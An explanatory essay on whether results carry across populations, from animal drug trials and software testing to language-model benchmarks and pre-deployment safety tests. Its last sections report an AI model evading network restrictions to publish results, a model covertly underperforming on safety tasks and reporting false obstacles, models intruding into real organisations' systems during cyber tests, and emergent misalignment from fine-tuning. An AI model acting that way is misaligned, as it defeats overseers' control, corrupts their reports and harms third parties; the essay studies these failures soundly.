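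The explanation based on CD28 may also be incomplete. *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which has to attach to separate receptors before the T cells respond. In one respect, rats were also apparently a better guide to the human response than macaques, although they are more distantly related to humans. The number of lymphocytes, the group of white blood cells that includes T cells, rose temporarily in macaques but fell by about 97 per cent within eight hours in the volunteers. St. Clair (2008), in *The calm after the cytokine storm*, describes later experiments in which rats that received a similar antibody also lost T cells from their blood, because the cells became trapped elsewhere in the body.

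Attarwala describes another drug, fialuridine, for which the main difference was how long the treatment lasted. Mice, rats, dogs, monkeys and woodchucks had tolerated a hundred times the human dose, and 43 patients had taken the drug for two or four weeks without obvious liver damage. In a longer trial, a patient suddenly developed liver failure in the thirteenth week. The investigators stopped the treatment for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill. Five of them died, and two survived only after liver transplants. Researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks for longer and saw harm from about the twelfth week. Woodchucks were a suitable species, but the earlier tests on them, like those on the 43 patients, were too short to predict the effects of a longer course.

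### The extrapolator's circle

Nobody knew before the TGN1412 trial that TeGenero should have compared effector memory cells in macaques and humans. The most direct way to find out whether macaques respond to a drug as humans do is to give it to both, but the human results would then make the macaque results unnecessary.

The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised this difficulty about animal experiments in *Brute Science* (1996). To justify an inference from animals to people, we need to know that the two are alike in every respect that affects the result. We can't take this for granted, because evolution has given species different ways of carrying out similar functions. But studying humans thoroughly enough to establish it seems to give us the answer directly. LaFollette and Shanks concluded that animal experiments are useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses about people.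 The philosopher Daniel Steel named the problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott finds similar difficulties in research on large language models.

*Models and mechanisms* argues that escaping the circle requires explaining two things. The first is how an inference can be justified even though the populations differ in some ways that affect the result. An account that demands complete similarity can't explain this, since no two species are completely alike. The second is how we could know that a model is suitable when we know only a little about the target, which rules out any account that demands complete knowledge of the target.

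Steel's reply is a method called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, stage by stage, how a cause produces its effect in the animal. They then use what they know about related species and similar substances to judge where humans are likely to differ, and compare the two species only at those stages. They can often skip earlier stages too, because if every route from cause to effect passes through a certain stage, any earlier difference that matters should show up there. The method requires some knowledge about humans, but much less than a complete account of how they respond.

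Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on maize and peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, but adult mice are highly resistant. Both are rodents, so overall similarity doesn't tell us which is the better guide to humans. In all three species, liver enzymes convert aflatoxin into a reactive form that can bind to DNA and cause mutations. Other enzymes can neutralise this form first, and mice do this much more effectively than rats. Human liver cells are closer to those of rats in this respect, so researchers can conclude that aflatoxin probably causes liver cancer in people too, without deliberately giving it to anyone.

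This at least partly breaks the circle, because we can measure how human liver cells neutralise a poison before we know whether it gives people cancer. The rest of the evidence comes from the rats, in which the reactive form leads to tumours when the liver fails to neutralise it.

Critics have questioned how well the example supports the method. Aflatoxin causes liver cancer in infant mice, so even "mice" is too broad a class for a reliable conclusion. Someone who compared only adult animals could underestimate the danger to the young. Researchers also had evidence from people who had eaten contaminated food, so the evidence that aflatoxin harms humans never came from comparing mechanisms alone.

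Steel's method depends heavily on judging correctly where the differences are likely to be. TeGenero did something close to it. The company knew that CD28 differs between species, compared the molecule in macaques and humans, and found a match. The difference that mattered came at a later stage, which the company had not thought to compare. Steel could reasonably answer that TeGenero should have gone on to compare cytokine release, a known danger of similar drugs. But the conventional tests on human cells did not reveal that danger, so his advice would have helped only if someone had also devised the right test.

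Comparing stages is also harder when the cause is not yet present in the target population. People were already eating aflatoxin, so researchers could study what their bodies did with it. A government considering a job-training scheme from another country has no local scheme to study. It can check whether employers and workers are alike in the two countries, but some stages will exist only once the scheme has begun. New drugs fall between these two cases, because researchers can at least test them on human cells.

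### The transport formula

If researchers know how two populations differ, they can sometimes calculate what a result from one implies for the other. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is possible and wanted to state exactly which assumptions justify the generalisation. They observed that researchers like to list "threats" to a generalisation, which makes them look careful, but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it, because those invite criticism.

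In their simplest example, researchers carry out a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the effect of the same treatment in New York, where people are older on average. They have the results for each age group in Los Angeles. The formula for New York is

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) *P*\*(*z*), summed over every value of *z*

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is a person's age group. *P* stands for a probability in Los Angeles, and *P*\* for one in New York. The vertical bar means "given", and do(*x*) means that researchers assign the treatment, as in a trial, rather than just observe people who chose it. So *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the probability of the outcome in Los Angeles for people in age group *z* who are assigned the treatment, and *P*\*(*z*) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. The sum is the probability of the outcome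 if everyone in New York received the treatment.

The drug example at the start of this section shows how the formula works. Suppose there are only two age groups, and the outcome is recovery. In Los Angeles, 75 per cent of people are in the younger group, compared with 40 per cent in New York.

| | Younger people | Older people | Los Angeles overall | New York overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover with the drug | 80% | 40% | 70% | 56% |
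| Recover without it | 50% | 30% | 45% | 38% |
| Difference in points | 30 | 10 | 25 | 18 |

The figures for each age group come from the trial in Los Angeles. With the drug, the recovery rate in New York is 0.40 × 80 + 0.60 × 40, or 56 per cent. Without it, the rate is 0.40 × 50 + 0.60 × 30, or 38 per cent. The drug therefore raises the recovery rate in New York by 18 percentage points. The researchers can work this out without treating anyone there, because they need only the trial results by age and a census.

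The calculation assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities:

*P*\*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) = *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) for every *z*

This assumption is much weaker than assuming that the cities are alike, since it allows any mixture of ages in each. It resembles a determination rule, except that age and treatment together fix the probability of recovery rather than whether a particular person recovers. The assumption could still be false. If older New Yorkers were more likely to take another medicine that blocks the drug, their gain might be 5 points instead of 10, and the true figure for the city would be 15.

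Some differences between the populations don't matter. If New Yorkers differed only in being more willing to seek the treatment, assigning it would have the same effect as in Los Angeles, because a randomised trial removes the influence of people's choices.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that researchers can also go wrong by adjusting for the wrong characteristic. Suppose they recorded people's language skills instead of their ages, and that these skills vary with age but don't affect recovery. They then find that skills differ between the cities. New Yorkers might be older, in which case the drug's effect will differ too. Or the ages might be the same but New Yorkers learn languages earlier or later in life, in which case the result from Los Angeles applies to New York unchanged. Both cases could produce identical data, so the researchers can't tell which is true by collecting more of the same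 data and need to know why the skills differ.

If the treatment itself changes a characteristic, the researchers need different weights for it. If *z* were a person's cholesterol level and the drug lowered cholesterol, they would have to use the levels New Yorkers would have after taking the drug, *P*\*(*z* | do(*x*)), rather than the levels New Yorkers have now. They may be able to learn those levels only from another experiment.

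The formula also needs results for every group in the target population. If nobody over 70 took part in the Los Angeles trial, there is no result for that group to apply to New York. The macaque tests of TGN1412 had a similar problem. Macaques have no CD28 on their effector memory cells, so reweighting the results could not have shown what happens when the antibody activates those cells. Baboons do have CD28 on these cells and would probably have been a better choice.

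Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method requires a good deal of knowledge about where populations differ, and they think any attempt to justify carrying a finding across needs such knowledge. The extrapolator's circle is therefore still a problem, though a milder one. New York's ages are easy to find without a trial, but the assumption that people of the same age respond alike is partly about how New Yorkers would respond. Trials in other cities can support it. If the overall effect varied across ten cities while the effect within each age group stayed almost the same, we could reasonably expect the same in an eleventh. A small trial in New York could test the assumption more directly. With 100 people in each group, it couldn't distinguish a gain of 18 points from one of 25, but it would probably show if the drug did nothing there or seriously harmed many of the people who took it.

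## Do a few test cases show how a program will handle the rest?

Software tests usually cover a far smaller share of a program's possible inputs than a drug trial covers of the people who might take the drug. A program that adds two whole numbers of 32 binary digits each has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Testers therefore use partition testing, in which they sort the inputs into groups, try one or a few from each, and assume that the program will handle the rest of the group the same way.

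Suppose a museum admits visitors under 18 free, charges £12 to those from 18 to 64, and charges £8 to anyone 65 or over. A tester tries the ticket program with ages 10, 40 and 70, one from each price band, and gets the right price each time. But the programmer wrote "over 65" instead of "65 or over", so the program charges £12 to visitors who are 65. The program can therefore be right for one age in a price band and wrong for another, even though both should pay the same price.

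*Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), by the computer scientists Goodenough and Gerhart, proves that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors. The proof applies only to tests that are reliable in a technical sense, so it is useful only if someone can show that a given set of tests is reliable. Running every statement in a program, or even following every path through it, is not usually enough. The museum's three tests do both and still miss the error.

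In *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) extended this theory with the idea of a revealing subdomain, a group of inputs that either all succeed or all fail. One correct result from such a group is enough to show that the program handles the rest correctly. Visitors aged 65 or over are not such a group, because the program gives the wrong result for one age and the right result for the others.

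With hindsight, a tester can always say that a group should have been narrower. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) explains why this is little help beforehand. Suppose we sort ages by both the price the museum wants and the price the program charges. The two prices agree in three of the resulting groups and differ in the fourth, which contains only age 65. One test from each group would show exactly where the program is wrong. But a tester who knows that the fourth group exists has already found the fault, and one who can prove that no such group exists has already proved the program correct. Animal researchers face much the same difficulty in the extrapolator's circle.

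### A program with a hidden counter

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, wrote out the assumption behind partition testing and called it the uniformity hypothesis. If φ(*v*) means that the program behaves correctly on input *v*, the hypothesis for a group of inputs is:

If φ(*v*₀) for one chosen *v*₀, then φ(*v*) for every *v* in the group

This is a determination rule like the one about melting points. Under it, an input's group determines whether the program handles it correctly, so testing one input shows whether the program is right for the whole group. Bernot and colleagues admitted that the hypothesis is strong and may seem unreasonable, but pointed out that testers often assume it without stating it. Successful tests prove that a program is correct only if the hypotheses are true. The number of tests needed falls as the hypotheses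 get stronger, from one for every input when the tester assumes nothing to none when the tester assumes that the program is correct.

They also defined a regularity hypothesis for inputs of different sizes. It might state that a program that handles every list of up to three numbers correctly will also handle longer lists correctly. This resembles Moore's bound for machines with a limited number of states, but that bound follows from a known limit, while the regularity hypothesis may be only a hope.

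The choice of groups matters even for very simple programs. Someone testing a program that decides whether a list of numbers is in ascending order might arbitrarily pick (5, 3) and (4, 2, 6). Neither list is in order, and a program that compared only the first two numbers would correctly reject both, but it would wrongly accept (1, 5, 3). To avoid missing such errors, Bernot and colleagues derive the groups from the definition of the task. A list is in order if its first two numbers are in order and the list from the second number on is also in order. Each condition can be true or false, which gives four groups. The two arbitrary lists belong to the same group, and (1, 5, 3) belongs to another.

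Their most instructive example is a faulty program for a stack, a pile of numbers in which a user can add a number to the top ("push"), remove the top number ("pop") or look at the top number. The program keeps a hidden counter that starts at 2, goes up by 1 with every push and resets to 0 with every pop. If the counter is 1 when the user asks for the top number, the program reports the height of the stack instead.

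| Operations | Numbers in the stack | Hidden counter | Top number reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| push 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| push 1, push 2, pop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| push 1, push 0 | 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| push 1, push 2, pop, push 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 (wrong) |

The first two stacks hold the same number and have the same height. A tester who looks at the top number, removes it and looks again will find no difference between them. But after one more push, the program reports the top of the first stack correctly and the top of the second incorrectly. A tester who grouped the stacks together because they looked the same, and tested only the first, would miss the fault. It appears only after a pop followed by exactly one push, so a tester could also push a million numbers and then pop them all without finding it.

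The description of a stack includes no counter, so a tester working only from it has no reason to separate these cases. Anyone who read the code would notice the odd branch. Bernot and colleagues therefore consider tests based on the description and tests based on the code to be complementary.

### Are well-chosen tests better than random ones?

Most people would expect carefully chosen groups to reveal far more faults than inputs chosen at random. Hamlet and Taylor found that the advantage is usually small. If a program fails on a proportion θ of the inputs it receives in ordinary use, then *n* random tests find at least one failure with probability

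1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If a tester instead tries one input from each of *K* groups, whose failure rates are θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) ... (1 − θ*ₖ*)

Suppose a program's inputs fall into ten equally common groups and the program fails on 1 per cent of all inputs. Testing one input from each group has the biggest advantage over testing ten random inputs if all the failures are in one group, which then has a failure rate of 10 per cent. One test per group finds a failure 10 per cent of the time, and ten random tests find one 9.6 per cent of the time. The advantage is larger if every input in a group fails. With a hundred equally common groups, one of which always fails, one test per group is certain to find a failure, while a hundred random tests find one 63 per cent of the time.

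In earlier simulations by Duran and Ntafos, 32 random tests did as well on average as one test in each of 25 groups. Random tests could easily be the better choice, since the tester doesn't have to devise groups. Hamlet and Taylor varied the simulations in many ways and found that making the groups more uniform helped surprisingly little, while concentrating tests where failures were likely helped much more. For instance, if a program fails half the time in a group containing 1 per cent of inputs, one test from that group has a 50 per cent chance of finding a failure, while ten random tests have only about a 5 per cent chance.

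Hamlet and Taylor therefore suggested "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to be faulty, such as those written by the least experienced programmer, those that have failed before and those a designer feels uneasy about. They also thought that partition testing was the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up in random testing.

Finding faults doesn't show that few remain. Once programmers have fixed the faults that a set of tests revealed, passing those tests again is weak evidence about the program's other behavior. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that one successful test in each of a hundred groups of inputs justifies high confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 25, which is similar to what a hundred random tests without a failure would justify. Confidence in a rate below one in a million takes millions of successful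 random tests, with an automatic way to check the answers, such as an older program that does the same job.

This calculation leaves out what the tester may know about how the program works. An engineer who has read the museum's program may know that it compares the visitor's age with two whole numbers, one for the end of free admission and one for the start of the reduced price. Correct prices at 17, 18, 64 and 65 then prove that both numbers are right, and so that the program charges the right price at every age. Without that knowledge, the engineer would know only that the program is right for four of about a hundred possible ages.

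### Exams for people and for language models

A language model is a program, trained on a vast amount of writing, that responds to text with more text. Its programmers don't write its answers or the rules for producing them, so a tester can't just read the code and look for an odd branch. The input can be any text. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers a question correctly today may get it wrong tomorrow. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that small changes in how a task is presented can also lead to very different results.

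Developers usually test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. Many of the questions come from exams for people. Examiners can test students with a few questions because they know a lot about how students learn. A student who solves three varied problems about quadratic equations can usually solve a fourth, and one who gets it wrong has usually made a familiar kind of mistake.

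People make similar inferences about language models. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people expect of a model after seeing what it gets right or wrong. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks from two benchmarks, and found that people generalise in consistent ways that a computer can predict. But the models did not always succeed where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

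A better model can make more mistakes in use if people trust it with harder work. Suppose a lawyer sees a weak model make silly mistakes, so she trusts it only to copy names from a contract, which it always does correctly. She then sees a stronger model answer difficult legal questions and trusts it to calculate filing deadlines, which it gets right nine times in ten. The stronger model is at least as good at both tasks, but it makes more mistakes in the work she gives it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and people have had more time to learn what such systems do badly, so the size of the effect may have changed. The lawyer's mistake is still possible with any model whose skill at one task doesn't imply skill at another in the way a person's would.

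### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain what must be true for an exam to show that a language model understands a concept. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that classifies every relevant example as valid or not. People misinterpret a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if answering them all correctly rules out these human misinterpretations. A person or model that does so must understand the concept, provided they misunderstand things only in the ways people do.

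A haiku is a poem whose three lines have five, seven and five syllables. Suppose, for example, that people make only two mistakes about haiku: some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem counts. Both groups will wrongly call a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables a haiku, so anyone who rejects it understands the concept. But a machine might also reject the poem because its rule is to accept only poems with an odd number of commas. An examiner wouldn't think to test for that rule, because no person uses it.

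A keystone identifies the right interpretation only if the alternatives are all ones a human might have, just as a few values determine a polynomial only if its degree is limited. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, for cases where a model passes the keystone but has the wrong interpretation. In one of their examples, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to complete a poem in that scheme. When asked, it correctly answered that its words did not rhyme.

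To find out how common such failures were, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked each model to define the concepts, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. Each model was then given three kinds of task using the concepts it had defined correctly. Economics doctoral students wrote the game-theory examples for the first task, and behavioural scientists judged whether posts from an online forum showed particular biases.

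| Task after a correct definition | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or doesn't | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the proportion of wrong answers, so that a model that guessed, and was wrong half the time, would score 1. Results varied between models. When producing examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 failed 23 per cent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL 62 per cent.

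The models might have had a mistaken but consistent idea of each concept. To check this, the researchers asked each model for an example that did or didn't fit a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the example fitted. GPT-4o's answers conflicted about 32 per cent of the time, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2 per cent, so at least some of the failures came from inconsistency.

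In another experiment, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly had to write related questions, answer them and mark its own answers. The researchers also asked it for slightly wrong answers, in case it simply approved everything. The marks differed from the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time, which the researchers doubled to 0.62. They call 0.62 a lower bound, because the method misses mistakes when a model gets an answer wrong and then approves it. That reasoning supports 31 per cent as the minimum proportion of cases containing a mistake, but not 62 per cent.

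It is harder to say how far these mistakes show a failure to understand. On the strict definition, a single wrong answer means that a model has the wrong interpretation, so a poet who occasionally miscounts syllables doesn't understand haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues answered the objection that people might find the tasks hard too with examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but human error rates on the same tasks would have been better evidence, because people who understand the sunk-cost fallacy can still disagree about whether a particular forum post shows it.

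A definition may also be too easy a test. Teachers who hear a student recite the quadratic formula usually want to see the student use it too. The researchers tried requiring a correct definition and several correct classifications before counting a model as having passed the keystone. Models that passed this stricter test were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. But all ten is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each question right would meet it only 35 per cent of the time.

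The failure rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models may do much better. Benchmark scores still have some value, even for the older models. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95 per cent on another sample from the same exam. But the score alone doesn't show that the model will do equally well on different tasks that a person with the same score could do.

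### Rating tasks by the abilities they require

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Mancoridis and colleagues review several reasons why a benchmark may lack it or give unreliable results. A model may find a shortcut, such as choosing the longest option in a multiple-choice test whose correct answers tend to be long. The benchmark may have too few questions. A score of 80 per cent on a hundred questions, for example, has a margin of error of about eight points. A single total can also hide serious failures on one type of question.

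A possible remedy is to describe tasks by what they require instead of by the exam they come from. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses 18 scales for the knowledge and abilities a question may require, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses such ratings to choose a smaller set of test questions, GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. Researchers can then compare the ratings with a model's results to estimate its ability on each scale, and use those estimates to predict whether it will answer a new question correctly.

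This makes it possible to adjust a score for a different mixture of tasks, just as Pearl and Bareinboim adjusted a drug trial for New York's ages. Suppose a model succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks that need little quantitative reasoning and on 40 per cent of those that need a lot. If 80 per cent of a benchmark's questions are of the easier kind, the model scores 84 per cent. An accountant whose work is only 30 per cent easy by this standard should expect success on about 57 per cent of it:

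0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 40 = 56.5

The calculation assumes that the model does as well on the accountant's tasks as on benchmark questions with the same rating, which could be false. Two questions may need the same amount of arithmetic even if only one resembles anything in the model's training data. The scales also describe demands in terms that are meaningful to people, so they may miss what makes a seemingly easy task hard for a model. Mancoridis and colleagues raise the same worry about exams.

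The ratings, though, lead to predictions that researchers can check, unlike a general belief that exams work. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that the ratings predicted success well on individual questions, including questions from new tasks and benchmarks, and that ordinary benchmark scores have been poor at this. If the predictions stay accurate across many new kinds of task, that is good evidence that the scales include most of what matters. But the evidence covers only the models in the study. Different things might be hard for a model trained in a different way, so researchers would have to check the predictions again.

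### One model with two scores

A language model can't do much without other software to send it the task, carry out the actions it selects and control how much of the earlier conversation it receives at each step. Developers call this software a harness. Changing the harness can alter the results as much as changing the model.

ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by exploring. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model must choose which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses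 features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
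| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score with the Standard harness was 62.7 per cent, and with the Provider Adapter it was 99.9 per cent. A tester who used only the Standard harness would conclude that the model's score depends heavily on how much reasoning it does, but the amount of reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. More games with either harness would have given a more precise score for that harness, but would not have shown how different the results were with the other.

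OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's harness preserved its reasoning and condensed the conversation. The leaderboard result didn't show that the model couldn't learn the game, because part of the difficulty came from what it lost between turns.

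Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's score of 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent, still far above Sol's.

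Which of Astra's scores is more useful depends on the purpose. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fairer way to compare models from different companies, and uses the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A business that wants to use Astra should ask which arrangement is closer to its own. If its software discards the model's reasoning after each request, the higher score is a poor guide. In another arrangement, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own maze solvers and planning tools during the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people it tested had no such tools.

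Even a perfect score with the right harness would mainly be evidence about games of this kind. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. It does not claim that Astra can acquire any skill a person can. An office assistant has to deal with vague requests and colleagues who change their minds, and no number of solved games would show how well a model does that.

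## Does good behaviour in tests show how an AI system will behave in use?

A business that wants an AI model as an office assistant has to know more than whether the model can do the work. It also has to know whether the model will refuse dangerous requests, stay within its permissions and report its own mistakes. Developers test for these things before they release a model. To get from the results to a conclusion about deployment, meaning real work outside tests, they need three premises:

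1. The model behaved acceptably in the tests.
2. There were enough tests to reveal any failure common enough to matter.
3. The situations in the tests match those in deployment in everything that affects the model's behaviour.

To predict from tests how an AI system will behave in use, we need both repeated trial, which can show that there were enough tests, and known similarity, which alone can show that the tests match deployment. Ten perfectly realistic conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand, and even ten million artificial ones could miss a failure that happens every day in ordinary offices.

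### How rare a failure can tests rule out?

If a developer runs 10,000 independent test conversations and finds no failures, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, a billion uses would still produce 300,000 failures.

The conversations also have to be independent. If a tester wrote all 10,000 by changing the names in 50 scripts, the conversations might provide little more evidence than 50 separate trials, and the limit would then be about 6 per cent.

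*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test. A model may refuse a request 99 times and comply the next time, so each query has a probability of producing the bad behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. Testers can measure it even if the first answer is harmless. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

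Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *Cn*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are positive constants that testers estimate from the ten most dangerous queries in their sample. On the left is the size of the logarithm, which falls towards zero as the probability rises towards one. According to the formula, it shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. If it falls from 8 to 4 between 100 and 1,000 queries, we can expect it to fall to 2 and then to 1:

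| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 37% |

With these figures, a tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would have only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer. Asking 100,000 queries once each would almost certainly produce several.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. This is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent would fall within it if the true value were 10 per cent. A simpler method did worse, and it underestimated the danger 72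 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for theirs. They also had some success forecasting how often models given different standing instructions would choose power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answers to multiple-choice questions.

Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same source. This was true in their experiments because they split one collection of queries, written by a language model, into "test" and "deployment" sets. They did not study what happens when the source changes, and they note that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. The method also can't forecast a failure that depends on something missing from every test. It would have forecast no failures for the stack program with the hidden counter if the tests had left out the one sequence that triggers its fault.

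### Longer tasks and more agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and staff had begun to use it internally under monitoring. In one case, they told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, then published the results. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

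OpenAI had relied on tests designed for shorter tasks. Part of the problem was that longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. A model that oversteps its instructions at one step in 10,000 will do so in 0.2 per cent of tasks with 20 steps, but in 39 per cent of tasks with 5,000. A tester could calculate the risk of a long task from the results of short ones if the later steps were like the earlier ones, but OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. Some failures also consisted of steps that each looked acceptable alone, so safeguards that checked one action at a time could miss them.

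Deployment can also involve many copies of a model working together, while a test may examine only one. If each of a thousand agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way around a restriction, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If a successful agent can share its method with the others, all thousand can get around the restriction, even though a test of any one of them would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

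### When a small change has wide effects

A business often adapts a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as computer code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A business that retests only the subject of the new examples could therefore be badly wrong to assume that the developer's results still hold for everything else.

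The 2026 paper reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, on risky financial material. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent. The model also became less honest on a separate test.

Insecure code, reckless investments and lying are different subjects to a person, so a tester would naturally put them in different groups. But the training evidently changed something in the network that they have in common. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found that the changes for the training examples overlapped considerably with the changes for the test questions. Some questions produced much worse answers than others, and the network's activity on each question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. This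 gives some hope of discovering which cases a network processes similarly, though sorting questions only by subject would not reveal them.

*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account of a different example, which the company found while using its own model. Researchers noticed that on safety work Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag a problem. The researchers then tested Astra on matched programming tasks. It met about 16 per cent of the marking criteria when they presented the tasks as capabilities research, and about 10 per cent when they presented them as safety research.

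The two sets of tasks were alike in every way a programmer would think relevant, so a programmer would expect a result from one set to hold for the other. An instruction to be careful widened the gap between them by half. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks there is no evidence of a deliberate strategy. He suggests that Astra may have treated the safety tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. If he is right, the description "safety research" led Astra to group the tasks with dangerous requests, which few people would do.

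### When the targets were real

Companies test whether a model can break into computer systems by giving it practice targets in an isolated environment. These exercises measure the model's skill, but they don't show what it would do if it came across a real target, because attacking is the assigned task and the practice systems belong to nobody.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and neither of the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed. Failures this rare are easy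 to miss. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the runs, chosen at random, would have had a 64 per cent chance of seeing none of the six.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company's systems, but continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded for poor reasons that everything was simulated. The newest model, which Anthropic had built for research, eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

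Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because it had given the models false information. This explanation is reasonable for much of what happened, but later experiments suggest that it is incomplete, at least for Mythos 5.

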